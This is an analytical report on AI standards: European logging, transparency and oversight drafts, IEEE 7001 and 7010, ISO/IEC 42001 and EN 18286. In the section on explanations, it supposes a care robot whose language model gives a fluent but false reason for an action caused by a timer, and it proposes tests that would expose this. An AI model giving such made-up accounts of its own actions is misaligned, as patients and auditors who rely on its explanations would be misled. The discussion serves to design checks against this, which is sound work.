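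The text of prEN 18229-1 that CEN-CENELEC released for public enquiry in May 2026 requires an AI system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life cycle. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the product after it goes on sale, and monitor its operation in use. An "event" includes an expected change that doesn't happen. For the care robot, that could be a failure to run its check for whether a patient is drinking.

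This draft also has levels, but they depend on the possible harm rather than the audience. The provider must determine the level of traceability "appropriate to its intended purpose". That alone would be as vague as the wording auditors struggle with elsewhere, but a table links features of a hazardous situation to specific duties. For example, if a harm would be irreversible, the provider must keep logs long enough to identify the harm and establish its cause. The provider still makes the first judgement, but an auditor can challenge a claim that a harm is reversible much more easily than a claim that a level is appropriate.

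The draft also requires less of a record than IEEE's level 4 does. In a note on the AI Act, it describes traceability as being able to reconstruct enough of how the system functioned to verify that it matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. A log could establish both for the care robot without showing why it took the cup.

The draft standard prEN 18229-2 covers transparency. *Transparency requirements for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), from the German electrotechnical association VDE, describes the draft as practical guidance on Article 13 of the AI Act. That article requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use them, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. It also requires instructions for use that cover matters such as the system's capabilities, limitations, maintenance, human oversight and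 logging.

The main audience is therefore the hospital, not the patient. Article 50 does more for the patient because it generally requires providers to tell people they are dealing with an AI system unless this is obvious. This resembles IEEE's level 1 for the public. A separate German specification, *Application-Oriented Transparency Requirements for AI Systems* (Meyer-Vitali, Martin Pena and colleagues, 2026), appeared in August 2026.

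### How one European draft became three

Until early 2026, prEN 18229-1 covered logging, transparency and human oversight together. The number 18229-2 then belonged to a draft on accuracy and robustness, which DIN lists as begun in May 2025. In older papers, either number may therefore refer to a different document than it does now.

The combined draft came close to public enquiry. The *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps to produce for a JTC 21 task group, gave 23 January 2026 as the expected date and reported that the Commission would assess every requested standard before its enquiry. According to the next newsletter (ETUC, 2026), the working group settled the last requests for changes on 7 and 9 January and sent the text to the Commission, still as a single document.

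The split then seems to have happened in two steps. On 11 March 2026, the Serbian standards institute registered a new Part 3 called "Transparency and human oversight", which suggests that the committee had already decided to give logging its own part. By 29 May, when DIN began a project on Part 3, the title covered only human oversight. Transparency had become a separate part and taken over the number 18229-2. Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government data sheet, confirms the new numbering as of July. Its list of major drafts has no entry for accuracy and robustness.

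The newsletters and national listings do not explain the split, so the two explanations here are guesses, and both could be true. The Commission's assessment may have caused it, since the Commission had the combined draft shortly before the split. The committee may also have wanted to keep the harder subjects from delaying logging, which was the first of the three to reach enquiry and could rely on a nearly finished international standard.

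| Document | Subject | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 12792 | Transparency taxonomy | Published in 2025 and adopted in Europe |
| ISO/IEC 24970 | Logging | Final draft by June 2026, and still in development in July |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Public enquiry from 28 May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency | Still a draft on 3 November 2026 |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | German public enquiry until 7 October 2026 |

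### Explanations that pass but are false

Suppose the care robot took the cup because a timer triggered it to clear every table at two o'clock. Its maker has added a language model that generates a plausible reason from the last few seconds of video. The patient presses the button and hears, "I thought your cup was empty." The robot has the function that IEEE's level 3 describes, and its answer is easy to understand, but the answer is false.

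IEEE 7001 comes closest to ruling out false explanations, because its draft definition of transparency requires honest information about causes. The definition would also exclude a button that always plays "I was following my instructions", which may be true but doesn't explain the cause. However, the level itself only requires a function that gives the user an explanation, and the assessor tests whether that function is present. One auditor might fail a robot that gives a false explanation because it doesn't meet the definition, while another might pass it because the button works. The first auditor would also have trouble proving that the explanation is false, since the levels that Winfield and colleagues describe include no method for checking honesty.

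This matters more now than it did in 2021, when a robot that could answer "why did you just do that?" probably needed software designed to trace its decisions. Having the function was therefore some evidence that the answers were sound. A language model can now produce fluent answers without any access to the robot's decision process.

A log of reasons, as in level 4 for investigators, would give the auditor something to compare with the spoken answer. But the levels for each audience are independent, so a robot can reach level 3 for users without a log. The logged reason could also be false. Software that follows written rules can record which rule triggered the movement, but if a neural network controls the robot, the log entry may be another explanation composed after the event, perhaps by the same model that speaks to the patient.

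The European provisions cover related problems but don't clearly require a system's explanations to match what it did. Article 13 of the AI Act, as VDE describes it, requires instructions for use to be correct. That would rule out a manual claiming that the robot only removes empty cups, but not a false answer about one particular cup. The logging draft covers events but doesn't require the system to explain them. The human oversight draft has a section on helping people interpret outputs, but no heading in the table of contents DIN published is specifically about whether that help is accurate. A requirement that explanations match what the system did would fit most naturally in prEN 18229-2.

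Even so, event records can help expose false explanations. If the robot's log shows that the timer went off at two o'clock and the arm moved a second later, an investigator has good grounds to doubt the story about the empty cup. A maker would find it harder to invent a consistent record of sensor readings and motor commands than a plausible sentence. But somebody has to compare the record with the explanation, and a patient who believes the robot has no reason to ask for that.

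A committee could write a clause that tests the explanation directly. "I took the cup because it was empty" implies that the robot would have left a full one, and a tester can check that. For example, the clause might read: "In each of 30 staged movements, the tester shall record the robot's stated reason, remove the stated cause and repeat the situation. In at least 27 cases, the robot shall not repeat the movement." Here, the tester would fill the cup and set the clock to two again. The robot with the timer would still take the cup and fail that trial. A reason too vague to identify a cause would also count as a failure.

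IEEE's level 4 for users is even simpler to check. If the robot says it would call a nurse when a patient falls, the tester can stage a fall and see whether it does.

These tests have limits. A movement can have two causes that are each sufficient, so a truthful robot can fail a trial because removing the cause it gave changes nothing. The three permitted failures only roughly allow for this. If a robot behaves somewhat randomly, testers would need to repeat each trial several times. A maker could also tune the explanations for the staged situations, and success there wouldn't prove that the robot gave the true reason for a real accident.

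Like an accuracy threshold, such a clause would suit a standard for one type of product better than a general standard. A standard for care robots alone could specify the cups, the clock and the falls. Winfield and colleagues hoped that IEEE 7001's successors for particular fields would add this kind of detail.

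## Choosing indicators for wellbeing

Examining a care robot can show an assessor whether it keeps a log, but not whether it makes patients' lives better, because wellbeing is a condition of the patients, and their health, families and finances affect it too. *Ethically Aligned Design* nevertheless asks creators to treat increased human wellbeing as a primary measure of success. An IEEE working group wrote IEEE 7010 to help them do so. IEEE (2020) published it as a recommended practice on 1 May 2020 and offers it for free.

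### A definition and twelve domains

Schiff, Ayesh and colleagues (2020), all four of whom belonged to the working group, describe the document in *IEEE 7010*. They quote its definition of wellbeing as "continuous and sustainable physical, mental, and social flourishing". The definition covers individuals, communities and whole populations, and includes having their economic needs cared for and living in a thriving ecological environment.

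This is no easier to audit by itself than the transparency principle. "Flourishing" has no obvious test, and no single product could be responsible for a thriving environment. The group therefore divided wellbeing into twelve domains: affect (positive and negative feelings), community, culture, economy, education, environment, government, health, human settlements, psychological wellbeing, satisfaction with life, and work. Some domains are broader than their names suggest. For example, government includes human rights, and environment includes pollution, waste and ecological diversity.

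Each domain comes with measurable sample indicators. Schiff and colleagues consider it a hallmark of IEEE 7010 that these come from established, validated tools. IEEE's *The State of Well-being Metrics* introduces many such tools. Subjective measures rely on surveys. Cantril's ladder, one of the most common, asks people to rate their life satisfaction on an eleven-point scale, from worst on the bottom rung to best on the top. The UK's Office for National Statistics asks about happiness, anxiety, life satisfaction and the sense that life is worthwhile. Objective measures use observable data such as life expectancy, graduation rates and income. IEEE recommends using both, because crime can fall in a city without residents feeling safer.

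By borrowing indicators, the group avoided inventing and defending its own questions. But governments designed many of these indicators to measure whole countries, and a chatbot with 50,000 users will not visibly change a country's life expectancy. IEEE 7010 therefore allows makers to adapt an indicator as long as they stay close to the validated version.

Bhutan's government combines nine equally weighted domains into a single index of national happiness. Makers following IEEE 7010 instead build a dashboard of separate indicators, much as IEEE 7001 uses a separate transparency level for each audience. A dashboard prevents a gain in one domain from hiding a loss in another, but it doesn't show whether the product did well overall.

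### The impact assessment

The core of IEEE 7010 is the Well-being Impact Assessment, which has five activities. The first three columns below follow Schiff and colleagues. The last column gives an invented example for a companion chatbot, a program that people talk to for company.

| Activity | What the maker does | What it produces | Companion chatbot (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Internal analysis and engagement | Answers five questions about the system, the need it meets, its users, other people it affects, and its likely impacts, then interviews users and others | A list of possible benefits and harms | Users report feeling less lonely, but one user's husband says they talk less at home |
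| 2. Indicators dashboard | Chooses indicators for those impacts | A dashboard that gives each indicator's source, domain, reason for inclusion and any adaptation | Life satisfaction from 0 to 10, and hours per week spent with friends |
| 3. Data planning and collection | Decides whom to ask, how and how often, then collects data before and after people use the system | A data plan, a baseline and later measurements | Surveys of new users and similar non-users, repeated after three and six months |
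| 4. Analysis and improvement | Compares the results with the baseline and with the other group | Findings, and changes to the product | Heavy users see their friends less, so the maker shortens sessions |
| 5. Iteration | Repeats the process | A better dashboard and data plan, and possibly a report | The maker adds a question about loneliness |

Unlike ordinary user testing, the interviews in the first activity include people who may never use the product. For school software, Schiff and colleagues would expect the maker to talk to students, teachers, parents and administrators.

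The dashboard is probably the easiest part to audit, since an auditor can check whether each indicator has a recorded source and reason. The fourth activity is much harder to audit. IEEE 7010 does not specify every action a maker should take on the results, because the right action depends on the product and the circumstances. If a maker found a serious harm and made one small change, an auditor would struggle to show that the maker had done too little.

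Collecting wellbeing data can also put users' privacy at risk. Besides survey answers, Schiff and colleagues mention health data, mouse clicks and facial expressions as possible sources. A chatbot maker that followed the method carefully might end up with a list of its loneliest users. IEEE 7010 refers makers to data protection rules such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, but does not set any itself.

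### From standard to recommended practice

The project began with a more ambitious aim. IEEE's *Wellbeing Metrics Standard for Ethical Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2017) was authorised as a standard that would provide "common measures to provably increase human wellbeing" and set a baseline for the data that systems should analyse and include in their programming. According to the authorisation, economic measures are not enough: a traffic jam increases gross domestic product because drivers burn more petrol, but few people would say it makes them happier.

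The drafts of June and October 2019 were still titled "Draft Standard for Well-being Metrics". IEEE (2019) dates the October draft to the 23rd. On 7 November, according to IEEE SA's list of approvals (2019), the Standards Board approved a modified authorisation under the document's present title, which begins "Recommended Practice for Assessing the Impact". The next draft, dated December, was titled "Draft Recommended Practice".

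The new title no longer includes "metrics" or "standard". IEEE's *Recommended Practice for Assessing the Impact of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (2020) still offers "specific and contextual well-being metrics" in its final scope, but to support the impact assessment. A contextual metric suits a particular product, whereas the common measures promised in 2017 would have let people compare products.

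Because of the change of status, an auditor cannot fail a chatbot maker for skipping the baseline survey, but can still report which of the five activities the maker completed. A customer could also make the activities binding by contract. A hospital, for example, could buy only from suppliers that had completed the whole assessment.

The loss is probably smaller than it looks. If every activity had been mandatory, an auditor could have confirmed that the maker surveyed its users, but would also have needed a threshold to confirm that the users were better off. The group seems to have kept most of its text, since the October draft had 105 pages and the IEEE (2020) listing for the approved draft gives 103, though page counts don't show how many clauses changed from "shall" to "should".

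Schiff and colleagues write that the status of recommended practice reflects the state of the field, particularly the need to better understand AI's impact on wellbeing, especially within organisations. This explains why a recommended practice was suitable, but not why the change came so late. IEEE SA's list gives no reason for the change, and the working group's chair, Musikanski, does not mention it in *A Short Review of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE)* (2020). No participant seems to have published an account of the decision.

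Two guesses fit the dates. Reviewers of the October draft may have objected that nobody could verify its requirements. The group was also due to submit its text for final approval that month, and may have preferred a weaker document to a long delay.

### What a pass mark would require

Suppose that a committee did want a threshold for the invented companion chatbot, and that it chose a life-satisfaction question with answers from 0 to 10. A tester randomly gives the chatbot to one group of people and not to another, then compares their average answers. The number of people needed in each group is approximately

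n = 2 × σ² × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Here σ is the standard deviation, a measure of how much answers vary between people, and d is the smallest difference the test should detect. The value 1.96 corresponds to 5% significance, so a chatbot with no effect would appear to have one in 5% of tests. The value 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, so 80% of tests would detect a true difference of d.

If the standard deviation is 2 and the committee wants to detect a change of 0.1 points, it needs 2 × 4 × 7.84 / 0.01, or about 6,300, people in each group. Halving the change to be detected quadruples this number, because the formula divides by the square of the change.

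| Smallest difference to detect | People in each group |
|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 250 |
| 0.25 points | 1,000 |
| 0.1 points | 6,300 |
| 0.05 points | 25,000 |

A committee that ignores a 0.1-point fall in average life satisfaction could miss a large harm to a small group of users. If a chatbot lowered life satisfaction by two points for 5% of its users and had no effect on the rest, the average would fall by 0.1 points.

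The wording of the pass mark matters as much as the number. Suppose the clause reads "The chatbot shall cause no statistically significant fall in life satisfaction", and the maker tests it on 200 people in each group. A chatbot that lowers life satisfaction by 0.1 points would pass about 93% of the time, because a test that small would rarely detect the fall. Makers would therefore have an incentive to run poor studies.

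The committee could reverse the burden of proof by requiring the maker to show, with 95% confidence, that any fall is smaller than 0.1 points. A harmless chatbot tested on 200 people per group would then pass about 7% of the time. Its maker would need the same 6,300 people per group to have an 80% chance of passing.

This clause is fairer, but a company of five people could hardly afford it. The baseline survey in IEEE 7010 would help. If people's baseline and later answers correlated at 0.7, adjusting for the baseline answers would cut the number of people needed to about 3,200 per group, though dropouts would raise it again.

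### Did the product cause the change?

Even a huge sample doesn't help if the groups being compared differ from the start. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) measured chatbot users' wellbeing with six survey items covering life satisfaction, positive and negative feelings, loneliness, social support and belonging. Overall, more intensive chatbot use was associated with higher wellbeing. But people who used chatbots for companionship reported lower wellbeing, particularly if they used them intensively. People with smaller offline social networks were also more likely to use chatbots mainly for companionship. These associations don't show whether chatbots made people lonelier or lonely people turned to chatbots.

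In *Positive AI*, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2023) describe several difficulties, including attribution. So much else affects wellbeing that it is hard to trace a change to a system, let alone to one of its features. Wellbeing also changes slowly, while developers optimise AI systems quickly. By the end of a six-month survey, a chatbot could be running on a different model from the one users first tried.

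Schiff, Rakova and colleagues (2020) observe in *Principles to Practices for Responsible AI* that many harms arise from numerous AI systems influencing social and economic life together over time. If ten recommendation systems each made political debate slightly worse, assessing each one separately might not reveal the harm.

The working group's members accept that attribution is difficult, both conceptually and in practice. While the draft was still open, *A New Paradigm for Autonomous and Intelligent Systems Development* (Schiff, Murahwi and colleagues, 2019) called good causal evidence "challenging but optimal". Schiff and colleagues' 2020 paper on IEEE 7010 argues that the difficulty is a reason to improve impact assessment rather than abandon it. The baseline and the comparison with similar people partly address the difficulty.

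This is a good answer for a company that wants to learn about its product, since imperfect evidence is usually better than none. It is less convincing for an audit, because a maker who failed could blame the users' circumstances and the auditor often could not prove otherwise.

### Which indicators, and for whom?

Van der Maden and colleagues argue that the most suitable theory of wellbeing varies with the context, and that optimising for one part of wellbeing can worsen another. On a discussion site such as Reddit, for example, designers may have to trade off autonomy against social connection.

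In its 2019 paper, the working group proposed "rigorous but flexible indicators", meaning that makers should start from scientifically valid measures but interpret them for the product, its context and its users. This seems sensible for designing a product, and the written reason for each indicator gives outsiders something to dispute. But if one chatbot maker measures life satisfaction and another measures loneliness, a customer cannot compare the two chatbots on wellbeing.

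Flexibility also makes it easier to find an apparent benefit. Suppose a chatbot has no effect on anything, and its maker runs a two-sided test at the 5% level on one independent indicator in each of the twelve domains. There is a 26% chance that at least one indicator will show a significant improvement, which the maker could advertise. A committee could prevent this by requiring makers to name the decisive indicator before they collect any data.

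*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) warns that both main approaches to measuring wellbeing, one of which is self-report questionnaires, have important limitations for comparing cultural or demographic groups. If people in one country tend to avoid the top of a scale, a chatbot could fail a requirement that its users average at least 7 there and pass it elsewhere, even though its effect on users was the same.

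The group comes closest to addressing this problem when it advises consulting stakeholders and interpreting indicators in context. A randomised comparison within each country would help more, because the same answering habits would affect both groups being compared. Even then, a fall of 0.1 points might not mean the same thing in every country.

### Firms assessing themselves

Under IEEE 7010, the maker chooses the indicators, collects the data, interprets the results and can decide whether to publish them. Musikanski argues that trust in AI can come from metrics of its impact on individuals and communities, but will not come from manufacturers' statements about their own accountability. In her view, a maker's desire to avoid harm does not matter if the maker has optimised the product for sales and profit.

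*Principles to Practices for Responsible AI* discusses critics who think firms promote ethical principles to protect their reputation while avoiding real accountability. Schiff and colleagues reply that a company contains competing groups of people, some of them sincerely concerned, and that a more charitable interpretation is more likely to lead to change.

Both replies have some merit, but neither removes the conflict of interest. A measured result is harder to fake than a promise only if someone other than the maker chooses the measure or checks it. Schiff and colleagues also suggest that following a voluntary standard can show good faith and reduce a company's liability. This gives firms a reason to complete the assessment whatever it finds, and perhaps to choose indicators that are unlikely to embarrass them. Publishing the dashboard and data plan in advance, and paying an independent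 organisation to run the survey, would reduce the problem considerably.

### Use and later standards

Schiff and colleagues acknowledged that there were no examples or case studies of IEEE 7010's use when it appeared. The document included invented organisations applying parts of it. *Principles to Practices for Responsible AI* applies the assessment framework to AI in forest restoration to show how the framework could help. No one seems to have published a full assessment of a commercial product, with data from before and after people used it. *Developing and Evaluating a Design Method for Positive Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes IEEE 7010 as more holistic than earlier design methods and better tailored to AI, but develops its own method.

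IEEE's follow-up work has not moved towards pass marks either. In November 2021 the Standards Board authorised P7010.1, a recommended practice on applying IEEE 7010 to companies' environmental and social goals. One of its purposes is to validate IEEE 7010 through wider use. According to the project description, *Recommended Practice for Environmental Social Governance (ESG) and Social Development Goal (SDG)*, P7010.1 "does not set metrics for measurement and/or reporting" and instead identifies well-recognised indicators to consider. IEEE still lists the project as active.

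IEEE SA's *Global Artificial Intelligence Systems (AIS) Flourishing Initiative* describes a separate group that plans guides and workshops and may propose further standards. ANSI's *IEEE Publishes Paper Prioritizing People and Planet* (2023) reports on an IEEE paper from that year, which recommended that companies hold themselves accountable to wider performance indicators that include wellbeing. Such indicators could influence managers, but they don't give auditors a pass-or-fail test for a product. The European Commission requested standards on ten topics for the AI Act, and wellbeing is not one of them.

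### What chatbot research offers a committee

Recent studies of companion chatbots come closer to the kind of test a wellbeing clause would need, although researchers designed the studies to answer scientific questions, not to certify products.

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) addressed the attribution problem by assigning some people to a companion chatbot and others to word games. Participants spent at least ten minutes on their task on an average of 6.6 days a week for three weeks. The study found no significant effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. This doesn't show that the chatbot was harmless unless the study was large enough to detect the smallest harm that matters. Three weeks may also be too short for wellbeing to change.

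The chatbot group reported a stronger desire to connect with other people, with an average of 1.95 against 1.46 after seven days and a similar gap after 14. A committee would have to decide whether that is good, since the chatbot may have encouraged people to seek company or left them wanting company they didn't have.

*Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with artificial characters. Sustained use for companionship predicted lower wellbeing, apparently because users interacted less with other people. The survey included simple statements such as "I am satisfied with my life" and "I feel lonely", which a standard could easily adopt.

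Between the two rounds, the researchers had to change how they asked why people used the service. The first survey asked for a single main purpose, but many participants had several, so the second asked them to rate each purpose separately. Researchers can make such a correction within months, but a committee that had written the first question into a standard would have had to amend or revise the standard.

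If further research confirmed that companion chatbots harm people by displacing human contact, a committee could regulate the behaviour that displaces it and leave life satisfaction out of the clause. An invented example might read: "In each of 50 staged conversations, the tester shall say that they are leaving to meet a friend. The chatbot shall end the conversation within one reply and shall not ask the tester to stay." An assessor could run this test in a day without surveying anyone.

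The clause would be only as reliable as the research linking the behaviour to wellbeing, and much of that research is observational. A maker could also pass the test and then have the chatbot message its users every evening at dinner.

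## Turning principles into duties on the organisation

Each kind of product needs its own test. For a companion chatbot, this can be a staged conversation about leaving to meet a friend. Auditors more often examine the organisation, checking how it decides which risks to accept, who is responsible, and whether its records match its decisions. One management system standard can then cover chatbots, robots and hiring software, because each firm fills in the details.

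Two of these standards matter most for AI. ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023 for any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI systems. CEN and CENELEC wrote EN 18286 for companies that must comply with the EU AI Act. The running example is an invented firm that sells software for ranking job applicants. Hiring is one of the Act's high-risk categories, so the firm might well follow both standards.

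### ISO/IEC 42001, from policy to records

ISO/IEC 42001 requires top management to write an AI policy that suits the organisation's purpose and provides a framework for setting objectives. The policy must also commit the organisation to meeting applicable requirements and improving its management system. Organisations usually introduce ethical principles at this stage. An informative annex lists eleven possible objectives, including fairness, safety, privacy, and transparency and explainability. The hiring firm might choose fairness and write, "Our software ranks applicants fairly." That statement is no easier to audit than the principles in *Ethically Aligned Design*.

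The firm then sets its risk criteria, which separate the risks it will accept from those it won't, and assesses its risks against them. The assessment must cover consequences for the organisation, individuals and societies, and repeating it must give consistent and comparable results. ISO/IEC 42001 does not prescribe a scale, so the hiring firm might score likelihood and severity from 1 to 5, multiply the two, and accept any risk that scores 8 or less. Suppose it finds that the software ranks applicants lower if they have taken a career break, which disadvantages more women than men. It scores the likelihood as 4 and the severity as 3, which gives 12, so it must address the risk.

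A separate impact assessment covers only the effects on people outside the firm. The firm must work out how the software's intended use and foreseeable misuse could affect individuals, groups and societies, document the results, and consider them in the risk assessment. It might realise that hundreds of employers use the same software, so an applicant with a career break could miss out on interviews across a whole industry. It might then raise the severity to 4, for a score of 16.

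Next, the firm decides which controls (measures for managing a risk) it needs. It compares its list with the 38 controls in Annex A to check that it hasn't overlooked a necessary one. The examples in the table are paraphrases.

| Group in Annex A | Number of controls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Policies | 3 | Review the AI policy at planned intervals |
| Internal organisation | 2 | Set up a process for reporting concerns |
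| Resources | 5 | Document the data resources a system uses |
| Impact assessment | 4 | Assess a system's effects on societies |
| System life cycle | 9 | Define how to verify and validate a system, and the criteria for doing so |
| Data | 5 | Record where data came from |
| Information for interested parties | 4 | Plan how to inform users about incidents |
| Use of AI systems | 3 | Use each system for its intended purpose |
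| Suppliers and customers | 3 | Divide responsibilities between the parties |

A firm doesn't have to use all 38 controls, and it can add its own. But it must write a statement of applicability, which lists the controls it considers necessary and gives a reason for each inclusion or exclusion. The hiring firm might include the control on verification and validation because of the problem with career breaks. It might exclude the control on event logs and give the reason "customers keep their own".

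The statement gives an auditor a list of things to check. If it includes verification and validation, the auditor can pick two software releases and ask for the test criteria and results of each. Missing results would be a nonconformity, the usual term for an unmet requirement. The auditor can also ask for the risk treatment plan, management's approval of the remaining risks, internal audit reports and records of corrective action. The excluded control should be examined too. If the firm's risk assessment relies on logs to find out why an applicant ranked low, the auditor could reasonably ask whether customers keep them.

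### The firm's own criteria

At almost every step, the firm makes the decision that matters most. It chooses its objectives, the line between acceptable and unacceptable risk, the controls, and how often it repeats its assessments. If the hiring firm had set that line at 16, it could have accepted the problem with career breaks. Its file would have been just as complete, and management would have approved the remaining risk in the same way.

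An auditor can object if the firm ignores its own limit on acceptable risk, scores similar risks differently, or excludes a control that its risk assessment shows to be necessary. A careless firm would fail these checks, but the auditor has little basis for objecting to the limit itself unless a law or contract sets a stricter one. A product clause that lets the maker choose the pass mark has the same weakness, but here it affects the whole system of requirements.

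This flexibility is reasonable because ISO/IEC 42001 has to suit both a hospital that uses one chatbot and a company that trains large models, and no single limit on acceptable risk would work for both. Writing the limit down also has some value, since a manager has to approve it and may later have to defend it. However, the standard doesn't require a firm to publish its risk criteria or its statement of applicability. An employer choosing between two certified suppliers of hiring software would need to ask both for these documents to find out whether one accepts twice as much risk as the other.

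### Why ISO/IEC 42001 did not fit the AI Act

ISO/IEC 42001 was the obvious candidate for a harmonised standard to support Article 17 of the AI Act, on quality management. But Smith reports in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that helps to implement the Act, indicated in May 2024 that ISO/IEC 42001 was not fully aligned with the Act's final text. Its concept of risk and its objective differ from the Act's.

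ISO/IEC 42001, like ISO's other management system standards, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty. That effect can be good or bad, and the firm considers it in relation to its own objectives. The European standard had to use the Act's definition, which combines the probability and severity of harm, mainly to people's health, safety and fundamental rights.

For the hiring firm, a slow program that loses customers is a risk in the first sense but not in the second. Biased rankings are a risk in both senses, because ISO/IEC 42001 also requires the firm to consider consequences for individuals. Under the standard, however, the firm may weigh those consequences against its commercial aims, using criteria it wrote itself. If applicants rarely find out why they were rejected, biased rankings might look like a small risk to the business while doing serious harm.

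The objectives differ in a similar way. ISO/IEC 42001 helps an organisation manage AI responsibly as it pursues its own goals, with "applicable requirements" such as laws as one input among several. A quality management system under Article 17 exists to ensure that particular AI systems comply with the Act.

Another obstacle, according to Smith, is that a harmonised standard must not leave arbitrary decisions to providers, such as which controls to select from the list in ISO/IEC 42001. The freedom to select controls makes the international standard usable by almost anyone, but it conflicts with the Commission's checklist.

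The European committee still reused parts of ISO/IEC 42001. Its enquiry draft of EN 18286 adapts the international standard's clauses on leadership, policy, objectives and corrective action, and copies one on documenting nonconformities word for word. The clause-by-clause table at the back of the draft shows no counterpart in ISO/IEC 42001 for the strategy for regulatory compliance, or for the European clause that covers suppliers, changes to a system, monitoring after sale and serious incidents. A firm that already follows the international standard would probably need to do most of its extra work in these areas.

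### EN 18286 and its definition of quality

EN 18286 is the first standard for the AI Act to complete the process. The public enquiry ran from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026, and the formal vote closed on 11 June, according to the standards retailer iTeh. CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026), a database of digital regulation. It became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October, after the Commission published Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274 in the Official Journal. The Commission announced the citation on 19 October, as Ingenieros.es reported.

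The standards bodies sell the final text, so the wording and clause numbers below come from the draft that CEN-CENELEC circulated in October 2025 and may differ from the final version. The scope, at least, has changed. The draft was for organisations that provide AI systems in general, while the final scope adds that the standard is primarily for those that place high-risk systems on the market or put them into service. The final scope also no longer mentions "improvement" of the quality management system, only its definition, implementation and maintenance.

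The second change may have fixed a contradiction. One clause of the draft required providers to "continually improve" their quality management system ("shall"), while a later clause only recommended it ("should"). An auditor who found no improvement could have reported a failure under the first clause but not under the second. The scope alone does not show whether the committee removed the contradiction or only shortened the scope.

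The draft's most unusual feature is its definition of quality. In ISO 9000, which supplies the vocabulary for ISO's quality standards, quality is the degree to which an object's inherent characteristics fulfil requirements, including customers' expectations. The European committee deleted "degree" and "inherent" and inserted "regulatory" before "requirements". Hiring software would therefore lack quality if it breached one of the provider's duties under the Act, and employers' opinions of it would not count. Smith notes that this surprises many people unfamiliar with regulatory quality management.

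A smaller deletion affects audits more directly. The draft removes "generally implied" needs from ISO's usual definition of a requirement, so a requirement must be both stated and obligatory. An auditor could not fail the hiring firm for ignoring a practice that everyone in the industry expects but that no law or standard contains.

The firm therefore has to identify the legal requirements that apply to its software, including those that protect fundamental rights, and write a strategy for meeting them, whereas under ISO/IEC 42001 it chooses fairness from a list of possible objectives. For each essential requirement, such as human oversight or accuracy, it can use a cited harmonised standard, a common specification (technical rules that the Commission adopts itself), another standard, or a solution of its own. If it uses either of the last two, it must justify the choice and supply objective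 evidence that it meets the requirement.

*The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, an analysis by the law firm CMS, describes the draft as translating Article 17 into concrete controls that organisations can implement and audit. This is accurate for some clauses. For example, a provider must report a serious incident within two days if it involves critical infrastructure, ten days if somebody has died, and 15 days otherwise, which any auditor can check by comparing dates. The committee could be this precise partly because the Act already contains deadlines.

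Other clauses are much weaker than their subjects suggest. Under the draft, the provider "should consider" consulting interested parties about fundamental rights, which only recommends thinking about it. The draft gives the example of a system for recruiting or managing workers, for which it calls consultation "essential". But our hiring firm could still conform without speaking to any applicants, unless another law required it to.

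The draft is also weaker than ISO/IEC 42001 on how staff can report concerns about an AI system. Under the international standard, a firm that selects the relevant control must set up a reporting process. In the European draft, the provider "can" set one up, so the auditor has no requirement to check. The features of a good process, such as protection from reprisals, appear only as recommendations.

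### Annex ZA and the limits of the presumption

The legal effect of EN 18286 depends on Annex ZA, a table that lists parts of the AI Act beside the clauses meant to satisfy them. The annex is informative, so it adds no requirements. Once the Commission has cited the standard, a provider that meets these clauses gets a presumption of conformity, but only for the corresponding parts of the Act and within the standard's scope. This is the table in the enquiry draft, with short descriptions of the legal provisions added.

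| Part of the AI Act | Subject | Clauses of the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Article 11(1), first sentence | Technical documentation | 8.7.1 |
| Article 17(1), first sentence | Having a quality management system | 4.1 to 4.4, 5.1, 5.3 |
| 17(1)(a) | Strategy for regulatory compliance | 4.4, 9.3.1 to 9.3.3 |
| 17(1)(b) | Design | 8.3.1, 8.3.2 |
| 17(1)(c) | Development and quality control | 8.4 |
| 17(1)(d) | Examination, testing and validation | 8.4 |
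| 17(1)(e) | Technical specifications and standards | 4.4 |
| 17(1)(f) | Data management | 8.5 |
| 17(1)(g) | Risk management system | 8.1, on a condition |
| 17(1)(h) | Monitoring after sale | 9.4 |
| 17(1)(i) | Reporting serious incidents | 9.5 |
| 17(1)(j) | Communication with authorities and others | 7.3 |
| 17(1)(k) | Record-keeping | 4.5, 8.7 |
| 17(1)(l) | Resources and security of supply | 7.1, 9.2 |
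| 17(1)(m) | Responsibilities of management and staff | 5.3 |
| 17(2) | Proportionality to the provider's size | Not covered |
| Article 72 | System and plan for monitoring after sale | 9.4 |

The standard covers risk management under Article 17(1)(g) only if the provider uses a risk management system that complies with Article 9. The European standard meant for Article 9, prEN 18228, is not finished. Until it is, the hiring firm has to show by other means that its risk management complies.

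Article 17(2) allows a provider to implement its quality management system in proportion to the size of its organisation, as long as it maintains the rigour and protection that the Act requires. The draft marks this paragraph as not covered, so a five-person company that simplified its procedures would itself have to justify the simplification. Smith says the committee tried to avoid requirements unsuitable for small companies, but included none that depend on company size. Since the draft, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, has amended Article 17(2) and moved the dates when the high-risk duties start to apply.

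The table omits the remaining paragraphs of Article 17. Article 17(3) lets a provider that already has a quality management system under another EU law, such as a maker of medical devices, add the AI Act's requirements to it. Article 17(4) concerns banks and other financial institutions with their own governance rules. Neither sets a duty that most providers would need a standard to meet, so these omissions seem harmless.

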